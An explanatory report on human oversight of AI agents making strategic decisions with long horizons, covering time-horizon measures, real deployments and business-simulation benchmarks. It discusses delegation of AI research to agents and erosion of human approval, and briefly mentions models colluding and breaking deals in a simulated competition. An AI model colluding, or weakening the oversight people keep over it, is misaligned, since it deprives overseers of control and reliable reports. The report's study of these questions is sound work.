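# Human oversight of AI agents that make strategic decisions with horizons beyond six months

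## What is a strategic decision by an AI agent, and what is a human in the loop?

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payments. Many of the jobs organisations give agents are short, and a person can check the result the same day. Some organisations now also let agents prepare, or even make, decisions about budgets, technology and ways of working, and the results can take six months or much longer to appear. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

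In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's planning agent studies sales records and suppliers' quotes for an afternoon, then proposes moving $20 million of the company's $200 million yearly budget into warehouse robots over 18 months. The board can agree, refuse or ask for changes. If it agrees, the company signs contracts in the first month, retrains staff in the fourth and lets the lease on its old equipment lapse in the eighth. Nobody will know whether the robots were a good idea until about the end of the second year, when they have run long enough for the accountants to compare costs.

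### The agent and the decision

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe agents as systems that "autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals". That definition leaves out who gave the agent permission, which matters a great deal for oversight. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, put it in. They treat an agent as a configured system with four parts:

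S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, credentials and approval prompts. E is the environment in which the system acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. A model's skill doesn't determine its authority, since a strong model may have no power to act and a careless company can give a weak one its bank credentials. Zhu and Cai's scale of delegated authority runs from recommending, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. The warehouse agent only recommends, but if the same model had a payment tool and permission to use it, the board would have a different agent to oversee.

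A strategic decision commits substantial resources or changes direction, is costly to reverse, and shapes later decisions. Three kinds come up most often with agents:

- **Resource allocation** divides money, staff or computing power among projects.
- **Technology adoption** settles which machines, software or AI models the organisation will build on. The reversal cost (the money, time and lost options it would take to undo the decision) grows as staff learn the new system and other systems come to depend on it.
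- **Changes to operational strategy** alter how the organisation works, for example by closing a support centre or moving production to a contractor.

The warehouse proposal is all three. Size alone does not make a decision strategic. A company may be able to recover a large payment within a week, while a choice of data format that costs little may bind it for a decade. Small decisions can also add up. An agent that places four hundred minor orders with one supplier has committed the company to that supplier, even though no single order would have raised concern.

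### Three meanings of "horizon"

People who write about agents use "horizon" for three quantities, and a long horizon in one sense says little about the others.

One is running time, or how long an agent keeps working. The warehouse agent ran for an afternoon and produced a two-year commitment. An agent that reorders stock every night may run for years, but each order proves right or wrong within weeks.

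Another is the length of human task that an agent can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using a suite of 170 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the time the task takes a human expert, the agent's probability of success has roughly the form

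p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the "50% time horizon". Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon. With h at 40 hours and β at 1, for instance, the agent would reach 80% success only on tasks of 10 hours or less.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate held, in about 17 months models would be able to finish tasks that take a person half a working year.

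Even a long time horizon on METR's measure would not show that an agent is fit to make six-month decisions. According to METR's guidance, the horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Zhu and Cai add that it does not indicate how long an agent can safely go unattended. In METR (2026), one of the measure's designers asks whether an agent with a "3-year" horizon would match a person who works for three years with a manager's regular feedback or one who works alone. The designer says there is no right answer, because none of the measure's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a human.

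Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. The same note puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in real research work at the company in October, agents completed 46% of tasks needing two to four hours of human labour and 35% of those needing four to eight. These tasks are much shorter than a week, though OpenAI's tasks and METR's differ too much for a strict comparison.

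The decision horizon is the time between making a decision and being able to judge its result. For the warehouse robots, it is about two years. This delay is why oversight of strategic decisions is a subject of its own. The horizon depends on the decision, so a better model shortens it only if it finds a way to test the idea sooner.

Six months is a working boundary, and decisions don't change in kind at that point. It is practical because it spans two quarterly reports and, at the present pace, is long enough for the model behind a proposal to have several successors. Two well-known frameworks base oversight on consequences rather than time. Bengio and colleagues recommend approval gates, points where work stops until someone authorises it, for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of the ordinary. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems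 the Act classes as high-risk. Some industry's rules may well contain a six-month threshold, so an organisation should check its own.

### What changes when results come late

The manufacturer has to spend money before it can tell whether the decision was right. If it spends its $20 million evenly, it will have spent about $6.7 million by the end of month six, when reviewers can see only whether deliveries are on schedule. It will also have committed to more than that, because its contracts require later payments and its old lease will soon end. If a reviewer waits for proof that the decision was right or wrong, it will be expensive to reverse by then.

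The result of a strategic decision, when it arrives, reflects luck as well as the quality of the decision. Suppose an agent is either a good planner, whose plans succeed 60% of the time, or a poor one, whose plans succeed 40% of the time, and the board initially considers both equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds that the planner is good by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5. One success raises the board's confidence that the planner is good from 50% to 60%. To pass 95%, the board needs to see eight more successes than failures, which takes a good planner about 40 decisions on average. That would take a couple of months with nightly stock orders, but about 60 years with 18-month commitments made one after another. Making several commitments at once would shorten the wait, but by less than if their results were independent, because a recession can make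 good and bad plans fail together.

Late results also make models harder to train. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Most strategic decisions also have outcomes that are ill-defined or slow to confirm.

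By the time the result of a decision is known, the people and the model involved may have been replaced. Between 19 November 2025 and 10 April 2026, METR added measurements for four successive OpenAI models to its public log, and by May it was listing a fifth that it had yet to measure. An executive who approved the robots may have changed jobs within two years, and the agent now running the project may have the same name as the one that proposed it but little else in common. Bengio and colleagues advise organisations to re-attest an agent's credentials when its underlying model changes, and to have a clear policy on whether credentials expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation when an agent outlives the session in which someone authorised it. That advice concerns access to systems, but the same question arises about whether the board's approval of a plan carries over to a model that the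 board has never seen at work.

### Six steps, and where a person can stand

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) examines organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk. It argues that these organisations survive partly because the people who propose and carry out a decision are not the ones who approve and monitor it. An AI agent is an extreme case of such a decision-maker, because it loses nothing if its plan fails. For AI agents, it helps to divide a decision into six steps rather than these four.

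| Step | In the warehouse case | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Cut the cost per order by 15% in two years without closing a site | Write the goal and the limits |
| Generating options | Robots, a second shift, an outside contractor | Add options, or ask which ones the agent dropped |
| Choosing | The agent ranks robots first | Rank the options independently |
| Authorising | The board releases the $20 million, or only a first part | Approve, refuse, or approve one stage |
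| Executing | Contracts, installation, retraining | Watch, pause or take over |
| Reviewing | A comparison of costs after two years | Judge the decision separately from its result |

People usually use "human approval" to mean authorisation, which comes after much of the decision has been made. If an agent compares twenty options and shows the board three, the board keeps the formal authority (the right to decide), but a good part of the real authority (effective control) may have passed to the agent. A board that lacks both the time and the knowledge to question the agent's ranking may end up rubber-stamping it, or approving it without forming its own judgment.

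A person involved at the goal-setting step has a different kind of influence. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that people should shape the conditions within which the agent plans and acts, so that nobody has to inspect each output. Michael Schrage of MIT has a practical version, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises. The organisation writes an "Agent Charter" that sets out whose interests the agent may represent, what it may decide alone and what it must refer to a human. Schrage pairs the charter with "Reflective Escrow", which holds the proposed decision and its reasoning for a time before anyone acts. The proposal is theoretical and has not yet been trialled, but it does take long-horizon commitments into account.

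The same summary mentions John Horton and Peyman Shahidi's finding that grouping an agent's tasks together, with human input only at the start and end, maximises efficiency. This is sensible for a job that takes an afternoon, but it would leave all the spending unsupervised in a job that takes two years.

Reviewing a decision depends on the records the organisation kept. Bengio and colleagues want agents' logs to include the plans the agent rejected and the retrieved information that influenced its choices. A reviewer two years later could use such a record to assess whether the robots were a reasonable bet given what the company knew at the time. Otherwise the reviewer has only the outcome, and the arithmetic above shows that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was sound.

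### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. The clearest definitions of a person's place in it come from the debate over weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. It has a human on the loop if an operator oversees it and can override it, and the human is out of the loop if it acts without human input. By analogy, an organisation's AI agent has a human in the loop if it cannot proceed until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it proceeds while a person watches and may intervene. The human is out of the loop if the agent proceeds and nobody is in a position to intervene.

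These labels describe individual steps better than whole agents. The manufacturer's board is out of the loop while the agent draws up the options, but in the loop when the board authorises the spending. Its operations manager may be on the loop while the agent schedules the installation.

The boundary between a human "on the loop" and one "out of the loop" is not sharp. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons uses "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, though it also has a separate term for the supervised kind (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Human Rights Watch's own term, "fully autonomous weapons", includes weapons with a nominal supervisor but too little supervision to matter. Its 2012 report describes a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and gives its operator about half a second to overrule it.

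A supervisor of strategy, by contrast, has plenty of time to intervene but may see nothing for months that would justify it. By the time the costs look wrong, an override is worth very little. Monitoring is a safeguard only if the organisation has chosen early signs to watch for and kept some way of stopping.

Mitchell and colleagues trace today's human in the loop to three origins, including weapons control and aviation. Weapons control contributed the person who authorises consequential actions, and aviation contributed the person who must prevent unintended harm while automation does most of the work. This second role carries a risk that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least ready when most needed. Researchers call this the "out-of-the-loop"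 performance problem, a confusing name because the operator may be sitting at the controls with full power to intervene.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" has a looser sense that includes people who label data or give feedback, and developers can use those labels and feedback to train the next model. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which reviewers approve weak work, a developer trains on the approvals, and the next model learns that weak work passes. Reviewers approve a strategic decision many months before its result is known, and until then a developer has little besides the approval to train on.

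## How much strategic authority do AI agents hold today?

AI agents do a great deal of work for organisations and often advise them, but in the best-documented cases people still make nearly all the commitments that bind an organisation for six months or more. Public accounts often obscure this by failing to distinguish between advice, execution and the right to decide, so a headline about an AI that "runs" a business could refer to any of the three. An agent that advises can influence a decision but cannot make it. An agent that executes may choose suppliers, write code or set prices, within limits that someone else imposed. An agent with the right to decide can commit the organisation without anyone's agreement.

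### Amazon and Zillow

Companies handed commercial decisions to software well before today's agents existed. Amazon's vendor managers used to forecast demand for each product, order stock and negotiate prices. During the 2010s, in a programme called "Hands off the Wheel", the company moved much of that work to algorithms. The vendor managers could override the software at first, but Amazon came to discourage overrides, and many of the people who had done the buying moved to other jobs, according to reports by Spencer Soper (Bloomberg, 2018) and Alex Kantrowitz (Harvard Business Review, 2020) that drew on former employees. The software's authority stayed within retail operations, and executives still chose which businesses to enter.

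Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. Algorithms estimated what each house would sell for, and in early 2021 the company started using its automated valuation as the opening cash offer on some homes. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow had limited its pricing staff's ability to challenge the algorithm's prices during a push to buy more homes. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It then wrote down the value of its unsold houses by about $304 million, closed the home-buying business and announced it would cut about a quarter of its workforce. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

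Amazon and Zillow both weakened the human override, with very different results, probably in part because their decision horizons differed. Amazon could tell within weeks whether an order for toasters was right, so it could compare the software's forecasts with its buyers' and learn which to trust. Zillow had to buy, renovate and sell a house before it knew its margin, and by then it had bought thousands more on similar valuations.

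Zillow's algorithm never had formal authority over strategy. Executives decided whether to enter the business, how fast to grow and when to stop. But thousands of individual purchases added up to a large bet on house prices, and the people best placed to question it had lost much of their power to do so.

### Andon Market

An AI agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. Andon Labs, the start-up behind the shop, studies how AI models behave in real settings and previously worked on Project Vend, Anthropic's vending-machine experiment. It gave Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive. On its website, the shop advertises itself as the city's first "AI-owned boutique" and gives Luna the title of owner.

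Andon Labs, though, made the largest commitments itself. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that the company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the lease and then gave Luna its instructions. The lease runs for three years at $7,500 a month, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's coverage. The total of $270,000 is 2.7 times the budget Luna controls. Andon Labs also obtained the permits and legally employs the shop's staff.

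Within those commitments, Luna has had wide latitude. It chose the stock and the prices, interviewed and hired two full-time workers, and set their shifts. It found painters on Yelp, briefed them by phone and paid them. It also applied for credit. It made some mistakes, such as ordering too many kinds of scented candle and scheduling too few people for the weekend rush until the staff persuaded it to add more. These did little damage, and most took days or weeks to show.

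Andon Labs also limited how Luna's decisions could affect other people. Fortune (2026) reports that the workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and that people at the company handle the wages when Luna cancels a shift. The News International's *Study reveals AI retail agent runs $100k shop in San Francisco* says the company can also step in, especially on administrative and legal matters. Luna therefore has a human on the loop for the shop's daily operations, and it had no part in the decision to open the shop.

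In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, one of its most serious decisions so far. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy, forgotten it, and had to be reminded of it before acting. An agent that forgets its policies within a few months is poorly suited to decisions whose results take two years to appear, though a better memory system might fix this fault. The dismissal also depended on Andon Labs, which held the employment contract.

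The shop has lost money so far, about $13,000 by late April. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, and rent takes about half of that. It predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. These results are weak evidence about what agents can do in general, because five months is early for a new shop and the model behind Luna is not the best now available. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, doubts that the shop has any clear purpose beyond marketing its creator. If marketing is the main purpose, the losses matter less to Andon Labs than to an ordinary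 retailer, and the company can give Luna more freedom than most employers would.

Andon Labs repeated the arrangement in Stockholm. It signed the lease on a café and then handed the premises and a budget to an agent called Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). When the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. But people decided to open a café, chose the city and premises, and set the budget, which are the decisions a board would call strategic. Petersson speaks of having no human "decision-makers" in these businesses, which may be a fair description of daily operations but not of how the café was set up.

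### Companies that build AI

The companies that develop the most advanced models have gone much further in delegating their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes this trend for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The paper defines "Handoff" as the continuing delegation of all AI research and development to agents inside the company, including high-level decisions such as whether a model is safe to deploy. It divides Handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Handoff would be complete when agents develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation.

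Companies have delegated execution to AI agents more than any other part of their work. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. At OpenAI, agents did less work than people as recently as June, but by November they were putting in 5.7 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. People at both companies now read only a tiny share of what the agents do.

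The closest measure of delegated authority is Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This sense of "leads" comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Anthropic calls the ratings automation levels, or AL0 to AL5.

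| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing of use | All the work |
| AL1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work in the same way |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of a task | Mostly drive the work, and review everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
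| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| AL5, "autonomous" | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

More than 90% of Anthropic's research and development was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. About two thirds of the work was at AL3, where people still make the decisions, and even at AL4 a person approves the output. On this scale, an agent can lead a task without having the authority to decide anything that outlasts the task.

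The 26% figure is also uncertain. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and Epoch AI concedes that its own ratings on the scale are "quite subjective". A different team might well have arrived at 20% or 35%. The rise from under 1% in six months is probably too large for the method alone to explain, so the trend deserves more weight than the level.

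In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues read too much into the figure, taking it to mean that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to agents. The share of work that an agent leads does not show who approves a release. In their more detailed discussion, they find that decision-making is the least advanced part of Handoff. People still set the higher-level direction, and chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and Responsible Scaling Officers (the executives who oversee a company's safety commitments) make the major go/no-go decisions.

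Their warning about averages is more convincing. If Claude leads a quarter of all tasks, those tasks could be scattered across hundreds of projects or make up the whole of a few. In the second case, agents would already be running some lines of research with very little human direction, while the company-wide figure looked modest. They want companies to report the levels for each kind of task and to flag any line of research in which agents lead everything. Epoch AI's list would need additions for this purpose. It covers choices such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing power, but leaves out safety-critical ones such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

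#### Choosing experiments and choosing goals

One Anthropic project shows how much work below the level of strategy can be delegated to AI agents. In April 2026 the company published the results of having Claude-based agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

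Pistillo and colleagues cite this project as an early sign that decision-making is moving to agents. In one sense it is, because until recently researchers chose the experiments. But according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The score also let the agents tell quickly whether an idea had worked. Of the six steps described earlier, people set the goal and agents did most of the rest, on a decision with a short horizon and a low cost.

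Anthropic compares Claude's progress with a career at the company. New employees fix reported faults, such as a broken export button. With experience, they work out for themselves how to investigate a problem, such as a network that slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. Claude can now do much of the first two kinds of work, but in mid-2026 Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

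#### The decisions that people kept

OpenAI gives a similar account of itself. In September it reported that people still choose what its research should focus on and which findings to follow up, and that they make the final decision to scale up, pause or release a system. Companies have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, but OpenAI's usage data offer some other evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, and that between January and August use grew across the phases but high-level planning remained rare. The same article reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning work after a security incident involving its agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. Pausing part of a training programme is a strategic decision, and nothing in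 the article suggests that an agent made it.

METR conducted an external assessment of Anthropic in the autumn, with access to internal data and staff. One of its conclusions was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication, so outsiders have limited means of checking this. The assessment also concerns AI's abilities rather than what Anthropic permits it to do.

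Companies face commercial pressure to give agents more authority. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Once agents do most of the work, each remaining human step delays a larger share of it, so removing each step brings a larger gain than removing the previous one. Competition makes companies even less willing to wait. Pistillo and colleagues expect the companies to begin delegating the choice of research questions, and then approvals, and they cite company forecasts that Handoff could be complete in 2027 or 2028.

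Outsiders would find it hard to see this happen, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a full list of the decisions that only people may make. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but hasn't said which ones. Until companies publish such lists, outsiders mostly have to take their word that humans make the important decisions.

### Seats on boards and in a cabinet

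A few organisations have given an AI system a prominent title but little power. International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, announced in early 2024 that a system called Aiden Insight would join its board as an observer. The system analyses data and advises the directors during meetings, but it has no vote.

In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that, from January 2026, its National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of federal bodies and government companies. An advisory member supplies analysis and opinions, but ministers and directors still make the decisions.

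Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further in October 2025, when it announced that its system, SKAI, would sit on the board as a voting member. Of the three, only SKAI has any formal right to decide, and that right is narrow. Its vote changes the outcome only when the other directors are almost evenly split, and it cannot commit the fund's money alone. The fund's announcement also doesn't establish that software can legally be a director.

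A board seat is a poor measure of influence. *Types of Handoff to AIs* counts a decision as handed over if a person is technically in the loop but in practice does whatever the AI recommends. By that standard, a planning agent with no title might have far more authority than SKAI because it writes the only investment proposal that the directors read, while SKAI might vote at every meeting without ever affecting a decision.

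### What company surveys can count

The main evidence about ordinary companies, as opposed to AI laboratories and publicity-minded start-ups, comes from surveys. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries. Of these, 23% said their companies made at least moderate use of AI agents, and 74% expected to do so within two years. Only about one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If those expectations are right, many companies will deploy agents before deciding who approves which decisions.

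McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* surveyed nearly 2,000 people and found that 23% of respondents' organisations were scaling up an agent somewhere in the business, while another 39% were experimenting. In any single function, such as IT or marketing, no more than 10% were scaling one up. An organisation can therefore count as a user of agents even if it uses one only on a help desk.

Both surveys date from 2025 and almost certainly understate how many companies use agents today, since the models have improved a great deal since then. They are also poor evidence about strategic authority, and a newer survey of the same kind would have the same problems. A company that lets an agent summarise meetings and a company that lets one place orders may both select "moderate use". The respondents are executives describing their own companies, and they may not know what permissions a team has given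 its agents or notice that a committee has stopped questioning an agent's recommendations.

It would also help to know the largest sum an agent may commit without a person's approval, and how long it takes to find out whether the commitment was a good one. Andon Labs' published figures partly answer both questions for Luna, which has a ceiling of $100,000 and makes choices that can mostly be judged within weeks. Asking a few thousand ordinary companies the same questions would give much better evidence of how far strategic authority has moved to agents than another count of how many companies use them.

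## How well do AI agents plan beyond six months?

Whether an organisation should let an agent commit more money depends partly on how well the agent plans. Hardly anyone has let an agent make a strategic decision and tracked the outcome, so most of the evidence comes from simulated businesses, in which a year or more passes in a single run. The best agents can now run a simple simulated business for a year at a profit. But in tests published between March and July 2026, agents did much worse when the costs of a decision came early and the benefits came late.

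### Staying coherent for a year

The simulation with the most recent scores is Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market. *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance after one simulated year, averaged over five or six runs.

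*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that, in an earlier version of the benchmark, every model lost track of the business in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to when the model's context window (its working memory) filled up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them. The leading models on Vending-Bench 2 now use their tools at a steady rate all year.

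| Model | Average final balance | Date of report (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | August |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September |

The September figures come from Andon Labs, the August figure from *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) in Vending Times, and the November figures from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times the best score. Andon Labs calculated that estimate rather than having a person play the game.

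An agent in Vending-Bench 2 works for a long time, but its decisions have short horizons. The scores are therefore good evidence that the best agents can keep a business going, but weak evidence that they can choose a two-year investment. They give reviewers less reason to expect an agent to fail in month four, although Luna forgot its attendance policy at Andon Market, which suggests that agents in real shops still have this problem.

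### When the costs come first

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder test, built at Princeton University. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers. Each simulated week it can change prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large clients and search the company's databases, mostly by writing its own code. The score is the cash left on the last day, and the run ends early if the company goes bankrupt.

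Two features make this difficult. One is that the agent cannot see what customers want. The simulation has 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a maximum price and, for any price up to that maximum, a minimum quality they will accept. A customer subscribes if the product seems good enough for the price, and may cancel if it stops seeming so. The agent has to infer all this from cancellations, support requests, payments and posts on a simulated social network. It doesn't know that some groups exist until it pays for market research. Customers' tastes also drift, and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

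The other difficulty is delay. The company pays for advertising and research immediately, but subscription money arrives with each billing cycle, and a research project takes days or weeks to produce an uncertain gain. Mistakes also take time to show. If an agent cuts spending on customer support, the cash balance improves at first, but later customers cancel and a worse reputation slows the arrival of new ones. A reviewer who looked only at the cash balance would approve of the cut for several weeks.

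In the mid-2026 version, Chen and colleagues ran sixteen models three times each. Only three models finished above $1 million in their best runs: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. None matched a simple rule-based program, which made $15.8 million by keeping its prices fixed, concentrating on a few customer groups and adjusting its computing capacity to match recent use.

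The agents that lost to this program were at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues tried various settings for its rules and reported the best, while the agents got no practice runs. Newer models would probably do better too. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Sol made 1.5 times as much money as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The spread between runs is more worrying than the comparison with the program. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each went bankrupt in one of three runs. A company gets only one run, so it can't pick the best of three as a researcher can. Good interim results aren't very reassuring either. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. A reviewer should therefore want a limit on how much the plan can lose, however well the same model did last time.

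#### Three ways to make money

The three leading models used very different strategies. Opus 4.8 explored widely and built a large customer base, then turned to collecting cash, became more passive, and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster, then gradually ran its customer base down to zero by day 420. Fable 5 retained a smaller group of customers into the final week and kept revising its plan until late in the run. It spent 88% of its product-development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors are slower to copy, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8.

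A board would see a bigger difference between these outcomes than the scores show. GPT-5.6 Sol's company ended with $11.3 million and no customers, yet it scored nearly as well as Fable 5's, which still had a business. Letting the customer base shrink is a sensible strategy when the simulation ends on day 500. In a real company, a reviewer needs to ask what a plan will leave the company with after its target date.

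Every simulated week, the agents had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the opening weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that later did badly. The comparison covers only five models, but short forecasts are easy to collect. A board that has to wait two years to judge a plan could use them to find out within a month or two whether the agent understands the business.

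#### Running out of money in year four

The longest delays are in EnterpriseArena, which Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, published in March. The agent is the finance chief of a consumer lending company with $15 million in cash, and has to keep it alive for 132 months. Each month it can do only one of three things:

- **Close the books.** This produces accurate accounts. Without it, the agent can check the cash balance and some raw records, but not the company's profits or debts.
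- **Ask for capital.** Debt is easier to get but brings interest and repayments. Equity (selling shares) is harder to get but adds no regular costs.
- **Pass.** The company carries on as before.

An agent that raises money without closing the books may choose a bad moment or the wrong amount. An agent that keeps closing the books may run out of money with excellent accounts. The probability that a request succeeds is

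p = p(market) × m(company)

where the first term reflects the state of the economy and the second is a penalty, between 0 and 1, for the company's own condition. Equity gets harder to raise with each successful round, and debt gets harder as debts grow. If the request succeeds, the company receives between 70% and 100% of what it asked for, after a random delay of one to six months. Suppose an agent waits until it has three months of cash left. Even if investors agree immediately, the money will take longer than three months to arrive in half of all cases. The agent has to raise money while it still seems to have enough.

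A company that goes bankrupt scores zero. Otherwise, the score is five times the final year's revenue, plus remaining cash, minus $5,000 for each time the agent consulted its staff.

Han and colleagues report that the simulated company survived in only 16% of runs by eleven models. The rate appears slightly higher in their table, where 16% matches the ten models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs. The failures clustered between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from good to bad. Two finance professionals played the same simulation, and both survived. They had more than $150 million at their peak, mostly from raising money aggressively in the first 20 months, while most agents stayed near the original $15 million. The professionals closed the books in 94% of months and asked for money in only about 3%, but they raised more than twice as much as the best agent.

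The agents made different kinds of mistakes, which call for different responses from a reviewer. GPT-5.4 studied the company in month 0, then took no action in 99% of months until the money ran out. Requiring human approval would not have helped, because the agent proposed nothing to approve. Someone has to notice when an agent stops acting. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, ran forecast after forecast, each based on an optimistic plan it had made without looking at the company's records, and put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. Those forecasts would have looked diligent to a reviewer, but asking when the agent last checked its assumptions against the accounts would have exposed the problem.

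The paper also emphasizes the surprising result that the small Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs, while a far larger model in the same family survived one. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the small model's favour about one time in ten even if the two were equally good, so the result is a poor reason to pick a smaller model.

### Conflicting advice

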